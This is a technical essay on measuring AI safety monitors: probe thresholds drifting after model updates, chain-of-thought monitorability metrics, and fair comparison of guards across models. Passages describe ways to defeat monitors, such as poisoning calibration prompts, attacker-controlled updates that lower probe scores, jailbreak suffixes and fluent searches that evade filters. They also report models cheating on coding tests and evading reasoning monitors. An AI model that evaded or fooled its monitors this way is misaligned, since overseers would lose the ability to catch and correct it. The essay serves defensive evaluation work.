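In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the first effect in 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Six of the updates turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. The rest were new versions or single stages of training. For each update, Shire and Kim trained a linear probe on the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran test prompts through both models without changing the probe or the threshold.

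Two updates were tested twice, with different prompts, which makes 18 comparisons in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by about 95% in one. The table shows four of the 18.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Catch rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
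| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.)

After the first update, the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts, but it also flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, up from 1.01%. When Shire and Kim raised the threshold until the probe again flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 35.1% of harmful ones, slightly less than before the update.

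An evaluator who tracked only the AUROC would have missed all of this, because the AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* counts a probe as stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70, and by that definition none of the 18 probes was stale.

Eight of nine comparisons failed in the first half of the study, against three of nine in the second. Shire and Kim cannot say why, since the halves differ in both the kind of update and how the models received the prompts. In a more controlled test, they trained one Mistral model for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. With the threshold unchanged, the probe's catch rate rose by 4 percentage points after the general training and by 27 after the safety training. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference suggests that training a model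 to refuse may also change what its probe flags.

### How scores move past a fixed threshold

Suppose a probe's scores follow two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 2. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones. Then an update to the language model adds 1.3 to every score. The threshold is now only 1.03 above the harmless average and 0.97 below the harmful average.

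| | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Every score and the threshold rise by 1.3 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

The AUROC stays the same because adding the same number to both scores in a harmful–harmless pair cannot change which is higher. The second row is close to what happened to the first Mistral probe.

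The false-positive rate also depends on the spread of the harmless scores. If their average stayed at 0 but their standard deviation grew to 1.3, the rate would rise from 1% to 3.7%. The rate grows by a larger factor when the threshold is strict, because few harmless prompts lie beyond it to begin with. The Mistral probe's false-positive rate rose about seventeenfold with a 1% target and about fivefold with a 5% target.

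Shire and Kim checked whether these two changes were enough to explain the real results. They shifted and stretched the old scores of the harmless prompts to match the new average and spread, then counted how many crossed the threshold. In 90% of 63 comparisons from the second half of the study, which covered several layers of each model, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Shifting the scores without stretching them was that accurate in 73%. Many of the comparisons were easy because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full method was that accurate 77% of the time and shifting alone 41%. The method needs the new model's scores, so it can only explain a change after the fact.

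### Predictions that failed

Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions in their own repository, most of them before they had the relevant results. Of these, 69 held, 32 did not, and six had no clear outcome or were never tested. Many of the failed predictions overestimated an effect.

The monitor's false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps of fine-tuning and closer after 100 and 400, contrary to the expectation that longer fine-tuning would do more damage. An operator therefore can't assume that a small update is safe.

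Shire and Kim also tested realignment, a proposed repair that translates the new model's activations into the old model's form so that the old probe and threshold can stay in use. They predicted that the false-positive rate would still be off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in at least six of nine cases in each of three groups. With a flexible linear map, it was off by that much in all nine cases of every group. With a more rigid map, which rotates and shifts the activations without stretching them, it was off by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases. The rigid map did better than predicted in two of the groups, but not well enough for an operator to skip measuring the rate.

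Shire and Kim also predicted that no single attacker could evade both an AUROC check and a check on the harmless scores. In their simulation, an attacker who controlled the update trained the model so that one category of harmful prompt got lower scores. In three of five runs, the catch rate for that category fell by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either check. A third check, on labelled harmful prompts from each category, caught the attack in all three runs. But they designed it after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

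### What recalibration restored

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. It needs no new labels. In the nine comparisons from the first half of the study, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

For the first Mistral update, the monitor's catch rate ended 4.5 percentage points below the old rate on one set of prompts and 8.7 points below it on the other. For the other models, it was close to the old rate or above it.

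An operator can use the same stored prompts to check whether a repair is necessary. Comparing how many the probe flags before and after the update identified 94% of the failures across the layers of the first-half models and correctly cleared 89% of the other cases. The AUROC check identified 2% of the failures.

The stored prompts must be protected from attackers. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold allows ten flags. If an attacker gets ten harmful prompts with very high scores into the set, they take up all ten flags, and the new threshold is higher than every harmless prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's test, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

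Recent traffic is a riskier reference for setting the new threshold. An operator could set it so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. But if the harmful share of traffic has since risen from 1% to 5%, the harmful prompts push the threshold up. In that case, the catch rate was 20% to 23% on the main set of prompts, so this method weakens the monitor when attacks have become more common.

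A probe can also start flagging different prompts while its overall false-positive rate stays on target. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini barely changed the overall rate, but the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before on 250 safe prompts written to sound dangerous.

### Tests of monitors that read written reasoning

Resetting a monitor's threshold cannot help if the model no longer writes down the information the monitor needs. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI set out to measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals. They define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an ..." (quoted in Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026).

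*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes the three kinds of test in the OpenAI paper:

- In an intervention test, the evaluator changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint changed the model's behaviour.
- In a process test, every solution to a problem must follow one of a few known routes, such as a named theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of at least one.
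- In an outcome test, the result itself gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible but the code passes its tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of that.

Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. At least 40 of every 50 hinted answers, or 80%, are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its catch rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. This estimate tends to favour the monitor, since the hint may also have influenced some of the remaining 20%. (Bürger and colleagues point out that epidemiologists call the 80% an excess fraction.)

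Guan and colleagues varied the monitored model and the monitor separately. Across models, they found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. When they let a weak monitor reason for longer about a strong model's work, the monitor's scores improved. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning also did better than those that saw only its actions.

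### F1 and the geometric mean

To compare models, Guan and colleagues needed to combine the catch rate and specificity into one number. A common choice in machine learning is F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

They argue for the geometric mean of the catch rate and specificity instead. Yong (2026), in *CoT monitorability*, explains why. Let π be the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, *c* the monitor's catch rate and *f* its false-positive rate. Then:

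F1 = 2π*c* ÷ (π(1 + *c*) + (1 − π)*f*)

geometric mean = √(*c*(1 − *f*))

Only the first formula contains π. The next table applies both formulas to a monitor with a 99% catch rate and 99% specificity, watching five models that each do 100,000 tasks.

| Model misbehaves in | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks | 89,100 | 100 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
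| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 950 | 84% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 0.17 | 0.99 |

(Yong gives an F1 of 0.33 for a model that misbehaves in 1% of cases, but the formula gives 0.66.)

The monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in all five models, but its F1 score is so low on the best-behaved one that the model looks almost impossible to monitor. A useless monitor can also get a high F1 score if misbehaviour is common enough. One that flags everything scores 0.999 on a model that misbehaves 99.9% of the time, although its geometric mean is zero.

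Operators still need precision to plan their reviews, because the geometric mean does not show what share of flags are false alarms. With the best-behaved model in the table, ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms.

Yong also notes that very different monitors can have the same geometric mean of catch rate and specificity. A monitor with a catch rate of 0.64 and perfect specificity scores 0.8, as does one with 0.8 on both. Among 10,000 tasks with 100 cases of misbehaviour, the first monitor would miss 36 cases and raise no false alarms, while the second would miss 20 and raise 1,980 false alarms. Yong warns that the first may be unacceptable where safety is critical, but an operator with few reviewers might reject the second.

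Many studies report the square of the geometric mean of the catch rate and specificity, which is the product of the two rates. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found that this product can hide differences in the catch rate. In three settings, the monitor's catch rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher when a nudge to the model was explicit than when it was implicit, but the product was only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 higher. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values bias its answers, specificity was close to 1 for every model, so differences in the product mostly reflected differences in the catch rate. Readers can tell whether the product hides or reflects such differences only if a study publishes both rates.

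### One monitor reading several models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model, Beam, with another open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same monitor and similar output lengths. One test measured deference, in which a model adopts a planted answer after reading that an authority believes it. The product of the two rates was about 0.90 for Beam and between 0.5 and 0.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Because the monitor was the same, the difference must come from the models, including which questions each one got wrong by deferring.

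A single model's score can also change as its developers train it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, kept the main monitor the same while training two small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Adding instruction-following exercises to a training mix of mathematics, code and science raised each model's highest score, from 0.54 to 0.63 for one and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the other. Most of the gains came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. Training one of the models on science alone made it slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code. Greater ability did not reliably come with higher scores.

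A score from one monitor depends on that monitor as well as on the model. Xiong and colleagues describe monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model, independent of what a particular monitor can do, which is too strong a claim for such a score. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what an ideal monitor could learn from the reasoning, which depends on the model, and two errors that real monitors make. A monitor may fail to work out from the reasoning what the model will do, or it may work that out but not recognise it as misbehaviour. If a new model reasoned in a private code, a monitor's score would fall because of the first error, even if an ideal monitor could still read everything. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to matter more for current models.

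A new model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra could evade OpenAI's reasoning monitors, although the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed it to.

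### The kind of misbehaviour still counts

The geometric mean doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, but it does depend on case mix. In the invented example of models A and B, the same monitor caught 78% of A's failures and 42% of B's, because B's failures were mostly subtle. If the monitor's specificity is 99% for both models, the geometric mean is 0.88 for A and 0.64 for B. This gap comes entirely from the kinds of failure, since the fact that A misbehaved five times as often affects neither figure.

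Real scores vary with the kind of misbehaviour even when the monitor and the model stay the same. Reflection AI's monitor scored well when Beam deliberately answered questions wrongly to hide its abilities, but low when Beam changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another example. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and specificity, which also does not depend on how common errors are. On mathematics, one of its monitors, OLMo-3-7B, scored 0.85 on errors that researchers had inserted and 0.70 on errors the models made themselves. On questions from a law school admission test, it scored 0.65 on inserted errors and 0.81 on natural ones. Testing a monitor on inserted failures can therefore overstate or understate its performance on natural ones.

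A monitor's score also depends on the role reasoning plays in the model's answer. Bürger and colleagues studied diagnosis questions that a model could almost never answer correctly without reasoning first. A patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found monitors very reliable at catching models that cheat on coding tasks. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to reveal something that takes many consecutive steps to work out than something that can change the answer in a single step.

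The tests can also give each model a different mix of cases. In its intervention tests, Reflection AI sampled 30 responses to each question with the intervention and 30 without. It used 18 of each 30 to find questions on which the intervention reliably changed the model's behaviour, and scored the monitor on the other 12. Using separate responses avoids favouring questions where the effect looked large by chance. But for each model, the monitor is still scored only on the questions where the intervention changed that model's behaviour, and these may be easier to monitor for one model than for another.

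A model gets no score if too few questions affect it. GLM-5.3-Flash has no score for hiding its abilities because it did so too rarely. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* leaves out five sets of intervention tests on which at least one of its two models hardly reacted, and an outcome test on which DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. Rarer misbehaviour does not lower the geometric mean, but it means the mean is calculated from fewer failures.

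## Measures that can be compared across models

No formula, including the geometric mean, can by itself stop a monitor's score from depending on the kinds of failure a model has. To compare monitors across models, an evaluator also has to control which cases each monitor receives.

### Leaks, harm prevented and the fall in attack success

Most of the useful measures combine the model's susceptibility, *s* (how often attacks succeed with no monitor), with the monitor's conditional catch rate, *r*:

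leaks per attempt = *s*(1 − *r*)

harm prevented per attempt = *s* × *r*

The two add up to *s*. In the invented example, the monitor prevents 39 failures per 100 attempts when it watches model A and about 4 when it watches model B.

Companies often publish a relative figure instead, the fraction by which a guard lowers the attack success rate. Success is *s* without the guard and *s*(1 − *r*) with it, so:

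relative fall = (*s* − *s*(1 − *r*)) ÷ *s* = *r*

An evaluator can therefore estimate *r* from two success rates without seeing any of the guard's verdicts. OpenAI's guard cut successful injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which would give it a conditional catch rate of 69%.

The relative fall in attack success equals a guard's catch rate only if the guard does nothing except block. Whatever it flags must cause no harm, and whatever it passes must turn out as it would have without the guard. A monitor that only alerts a reviewer can flag 90% of failures without lowering attack success. A defence that rewrites prompts can cause new failures. With one such defence, Phi-4's compliance rose from 24% to 36%, a relative fall of minus 50%, which cannot be a catch rate because catch rates are never negative.

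The equation also does not hold when attackers retry. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks would succeed against a model without a guard, and the guard blocks 40 of those, so *r* is 80%. If the 40 blocked attackers each try once more with the same odds, four of them succeed. The number of successful attacks then falls from 50 to 14, a 72% reduction. A similar effect occurs when a blocked agent finds another route to the same harmful result.

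None of these measures counts false alarms, so each should be reported with a false-positive rate. The guard's share of refusals does not belong with these measures because Zhang and colleagues designed it to measure attribution.

### Every model sets its own test

As the case of models A and B showed, *r* is the right figure for someone running one model, but researchers cannot use it to rank monitors tested on different models.

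Researchers ran into this problem some years earlier when trying to detect the mistakes of image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They used confidence scores to estimate whether each answer was right. They compared these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) objected in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that "every model induces its own binary classification problem". Two classifiers get different pictures wrong, so their AUROCs measure performance on different tasks.

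Ashukha and colleagues allow comparisons across models when the positive cases are the same for every model, as in detecting images from outside a classifier's domain. A monitor's catch rate over all harmful requests meets this condition, though it also counts requests that the model would have refused. Adversarial attacks don't meet it if the attacker adapts to each model, because each model then receives different inputs.

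*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes how a detection method can score better by changing the mistakes the classifier makes, which some methods do by retraining it. Suppose a classifier makes ten mistakes that are hard to detect, and the detector's AUROC is 0.70. Retraining adds ten obvious mistakes that score below every correct answer and leaves the old ones as hard to detect as before. The AUROC rises to 0.85, the average of 0.70 and 1.00, although the classifier is now wrong twice as often.

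Their remedy is to keep the classifier's architecture and training the same for every method, with a few exceptions, and to use a score that also counts the classifier's accuracy. This score, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among the answers that remain after the least confident ones are discarded, averaged over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better. In their comparison, the best method overall was one of the simplest, which uses the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category.

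A joint score of this kind suits someone choosing a whole system. It is less useful to someone who already has a model and wants a monitor, because a poor monitor paired with an accurate model can score higher than a good monitor paired with a weak model. The number of leaks per attempt has the same limitation.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Engineers who build monitors for cars and aircraft have published measures very close to *s* × *r* and *s*(1 − *r*). Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, call them safety gain and residual hazard, and add availability cost, the loss of useful work that the monitor causes. In the simplest case, every error by the model is equally dangerous and every false alarm equally costly. If *f* is the monitor's false-positive rate on cases the model handles correctly, then:

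availability cost = (1 − *s*) × *f*

Other researchers have adopted the three measures, including for a monitor of automated driving in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025).

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the intended approach, another compares brightness and similar image statistics with the training images, and another reads the model's internal features. The last two columns below convert gain and cost back into rates by dividing gain by 0.202 and cost by 0.798.

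| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors have nearly equal safety gains, but their converted rates are not equally good. The image-statistics monitor catches barely more errors than rejecting a fifth of all images at random would, while the monitor that uses internal features clearly does better than chance.

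Safety gain and availability cost both change with the model's error rate, even when the monitor's behaviour doesn't. Dario and colleagues added three levels of noise to the images, and the image-statistics monitor rejected almost all of them at every level. Its safety gain rose from 0.319 to 0.600 and then 0.816 because the model made more errors. Its availability cost fell from 0.679 to 0.400 and then 0.184 because there were fewer correct readings for it to reject. On these two measures, a monitor that rejects everything scores best when the model it watches makes the most errors. Guerin and colleagues warn that their figures hold only for one model and one set of operating conditions.

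The general version of the measures compares what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. The result can be very different from one that assumes all errors matter equally. In one test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. The monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe candidates, but the hazard of the final choice fell only about a third, from 0.320 to 0.212. The monitor can also add hazard, because rejecting a good zone can force the drone to land somewhere worse.

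A simulated car gave a similar result. Its monitor caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors but prevented only half of the accidents, and it reduced the car's running time by 80%. (With 53 simulations and accidents in 15% of them, that is about four accidents out of eight.)

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the method behind such results. Researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. An evaluator can do this with a language-model agent in a sandbox. The agent may act differently on each run, so the evaluator needs to run every scenario several times in each condition.

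### The same transcripts for every monitor

The simplest way to compare monitors fairly is to give them all the same transcripts, as Apollo Research did with its inserted failures. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical tests, notes that such a paired design automatically accounts for differences in how common the disease is, whereas other comparisons need an adjustment.

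Pairing usually improves precision too. Suppose two monitors read the same 200 failures, and one catches 130 while the other catches 140. If they disagree on only 20 cases, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 2.2 points. If each monitor read a separate set of 200 failures, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and reducing it to 2.2 points would take about 900 failures per monitor.

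Text monitors suit this design because they can read a transcript from any model. Probes are harder to include. An evaluator can run model A's transcript through model B and record the activations, but model B did not generate the text, so its activations may differ from those it has when model B itself misbehaves.

Monitors' results on a shared set still depend on its mix of cases. If all the failures come from one model, their ranking applies to that model and perhaps to others that fail in similar ways.

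### Every monitor with every model

An evaluator who wants a conclusion about models in general can pair every monitor with every model. Radiologists use the same design to compare two kinds of scan. Each reader interprets both scans of every patient, because readers may differ in which kind they read better. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires studies with multiple readers and multiple cases before new imaging products go on sale.

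Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate how many readers and patients a multireader study needs. They start with an experiment where five radiologists read two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, looking for tears in the aorta. For an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC difference of 0.05, a similar study would need 170 patients with six readers, or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough, because adding patients cannot rule out that these three readers happen to do better with one kind of scan.

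Target models play the same role in a study of monitors as readers do in a diagnostic study. Testing two monitors on thousands of attacks against one or two models gives a precise answer for those models but very little evidence about others. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a conclusion about readers in general. A study of monitors probably needs more than four target models, because models from the same developer resemble each other and a handful of models is not a random sample.

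Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a small study of this kind, with five monitors that block prompts and two target models, Vicuna-7B and the more strongly safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that four of the monitors blocked, whether or not the model would have answered. The requests were either plain or followed by a fixed string of characters meant to defeat safety training. (The remaining monitor blocked nothing.)

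| Monitor | Plain, Vicuna | Plain, Llama 2 | With string, Vicuna | With string, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 94% | 22% | 93% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The guard model and the filter did equally well with both models, but the probes did not. The middle-layer probe blocked 93% of the requests with the added string when the target was Llama 2 and 22% when it was Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that evaluators must measure a probe again for each target, while a text filter's block rate depends only on the type of attack. Their claim about text filters is true of block rates over all requests, but not of a text guard's conditional catch rate.

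### Separating the monitor's effect from the model's

With results from every pair, a logistic regression can estimate how much of the catch rate comes from the monitor and how much from the model. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss:

log-odds of a catch = constant + monitor + model + (monitor × model)

The monitor term measures how well a monitor performs across all the models. The model term measures how easy a model's failures are to catch across all the monitors. The last term, the interaction, captures any effect specific to one pair of monitor and model. The next table adds a hypothetical probe, developed on model A, to the two monitors from the original example.

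| Monitor | Catch rate behind model A | Catch rate behind model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 78% | 42% |
| Rival monitor | 84% | 51% |
| Probe developed on model A | 90% | 30% |

The rival monitor's odds of a catch are about 1.5 times the original monitor's behind model A and 1.4 times behind model B. The interaction between these two monitors and the models is therefore close to zero, and a single odds ratio can summarize the rival's advantage. The probe's odds are 2.5 times the original monitor's behind model A but only 0.6 times behind model B. This interaction is large, and whether the probe or the original monitor is better depends on the model.

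A large interaction between monitor and model can arise because the monitor is tied to one model's internals or because the models fail in different ways. For example, a text monitor that reads code badly will do worse when it watches a model that mostly fails in code. Adding terms for the type of failure can distinguish these explanations. If the interaction then disappears, the mix of failure types caused it, and standardisation can correct for it. If it remains, an operator has to test the monitor with each model.

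Individual cases also differ in difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a regression that gives each harmful behaviour its own difficulty, which is the same for every defence. The choice of behaviour accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded. An analysis that ignored these differences would count many attempts at a few behaviours as independent evidence.

Evaluators also need repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models benchmark scores in terms of the system, the test item and the judge. It points out that a single run cannot separate an interaction of all three from noise, and its design uses three runs. Monitors that reason before giving a verdict also need to be run repeatedly, since gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict between runs on roughly a fifth of Karne's requests.

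The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The rival monitor leads by 6 percentage points when watching model A and by 9 when watching model B, but its lead in log-odds is nearly the same for both. Studies should publish the catch rate for every pair of monitor and model along with the regression.

### A standardised catch rate

Often nobody has tested every monitor with every model, and a reader has only separate studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn against comparing a medical test's accuracy in hospital patients with the accuracy of a national screening programme. Standardisation allows a limited comparison. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates between a young population and an old one, by applying each population's age-specific rates to the same mix of ages. For a monitor, the evaluator divides failures into types, called strata, measures the catch rate in each,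 and averages those rates with fixed weights:

standardised catch rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₁ is the catch rate in the first stratum, *w*₁ is that stratum's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With blatant and subtle failures weighted equally, the original monitor's standardised rate is 60% whether it watches model A or model B. The rival's is 67.5% with either model, so the better monitor now scores higher whichever model each firm used.

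Choosing a mix other than the even one can change the ranking. Karne published catch rates on answered requests at each level of explicitness, so it is possible to try two mixes. One is Gemma's own mix, which weights each level by the number of requests Gemma answered.

| Monitor | Indirect (340) | Direct (71) | Blunt (12) | Gemma's own mix | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 47% | 73% | 75% | 52% | 65% |
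| gpt-oss-safeguard | 55% | 39% | 42% | 52% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard | 26% | 69% | 75% | 35% | 57% |
| Attention probe | 22% | 68% | 75% | 31% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 35% | 50% | 11% | 30% |

WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard tie on Gemma's own mix, but with equal weights WildGuard leads by 20 points and gpt-oss-safeguard drops to fourth of the five. Leaving aside the few blunt requests, gpt-oss-safeguard is better only if indirect requests make up more than about 81% of the failures. No choice of weights can put Qwen3Guard ahead of WildGuard, because WildGuard does at least as well at every level. If a study publishes the rate in each stratum, readers can check whether a ranking depends on the mix and apply a mix that resembles their own traffic.

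Standardisation also requires strata that people can identify without knowing the monitor's verdict. Defining "subtle" failures as the ones monitors miss would be circular. Even an independent definition can be hard to apply. Karne's annotators usually recognised the indirect wording but often confused the direct and blunt versions, so another laboratory might sort the same requests differently. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a logistic regression can use a continuous trait, which avoids forcing borderline cases into a group.

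Even with good labels, scores may not be comparable across models if the cases within a stratum still differ. Among indirect requests, Qwen3Guard's catch rate on answered requests was about 10 points higher with Qwen3-32B than with Gemma, so adjusting for explicitness would not have made its two scores equal. Finer strata might help, but each would contain fewer failures.

### Attacks that change with the monitor

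Using fixed transcripts and fixed weights assumes that the attacks stay the same, which is unrealistic once attackers know about the monitor. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the filter for improbable text blocked every request with the added string, but none of the 100 requests that an automated search wrote in fluent sentences.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model was the only strong defence against that search, cutting attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. When another language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19% of attacks succeeded against the same guard, with a thirtieth of the search budget. They therefore treat a defence's strength as a property of the combination of defences, attacker and target.

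For the same reason, an evaluator can't calculate how much leaks past several monitors together by multiplying their separate miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the success rate of attacks against a stack of defences from tests of each defence alone, and the estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to judge.

Comparing monitors and estimating risk require separate tests. Running monitors on the same fixed set of attacks can show which one recognises more of them. To estimate how many attacks will get through in use, the evaluator has to attack the complete system and state the attack budget and how much the attacker knows about the monitor. This estimate applies only to the system tested and will go out of date as attacks improve.

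### Models that rarely fail

A monitor's catch rate is imprecise when the model it watches rarely fails. Gemma answered 12 of Karne's blunt requests, and three of the monitors each caught 9 of those, a rate with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. Narrowing the interval to roughly 10 points either side would take about 72 failures, which would require about 3,900 blunt requests at Gemma's failure rate.

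Equal weights make the problem worse because they give those 12 requests a third of the weight. The 12 requests contribute about four fifths of the sampling variance in WildGuard's standardised rate.

The leak rate is much easier to estimate. Three of the 647 blunt requests got an answer and escaped the monitor, a rate of 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. An operator can therefore know that few such requests get through while knowing very little about how good the monitor is. The leak rate may suffice for deciding whether the system is safe enough against those requests, but it doesn't suffice for choosing between two monitors, because the model's refusals would keep leaks low with either one.

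Evaluators can get more failures by testing on a weaker model, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did when they made Vicuna their main target. A larger share of the weaker model's failures will probably be easy to catch, so the unadjusted catch rate would overstate how well the monitor performs on the robust model. Standardising to the robust model's mix of easy and hard failures corrects part of that error if the weaker model produces enough hard failures.

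### Proposals that borrow from diagnostic testing

No published proposal appears to apply spectrum bias or verification bias by name to AI safety monitors. The closest work, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), studies medical advice from language models. It adapts STARD-AI, the AI version of the STARD standard, and treats a judge model as the test under evaluation, with an independent judge and blinded clinicians as the reference standard.

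Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, takes a measure from epidemiology called Youden's *J*:

*J* = catch rate + specificity − 1

A perfect test has a *J* of 1, and a test that flags at random has a *J* of 0. Like the geometric mean, *J* does not depend on how common the condition is. Fiedler proposes publishing a judge's *J* for each model it marks, along with the difference between models. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.181 on the answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.528 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the values were much closer, at 0.642 and 0.671. The gap in a judge's reliability between two models can therefore depend on the subject.

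This matters for susceptibility because a judge usually decides whether an attack worked. Suppose model C does harm on 40% of attempts and model D on 42%. The judge catches 70% of model C's failures with a false-positive rate of 30%, and 80% of model D's with a false-positive rate of 20%. It therefore labels 46% of model C's responses harmful and 45.2% of model D's. Correcting both figures with the Rogan–Gladen formula and the error rates measured on model C gives 40% for model C and 38% for model D. Model D then looks safer, although it is more susceptible. Fiedler found a similar reversal in the biology data, with a confidence interval that lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

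*Catching One in Five* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to a check on a commercial agent that handles transactions. In one batch, the check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags to rescale, the formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less, whatever catch rate one assumes.

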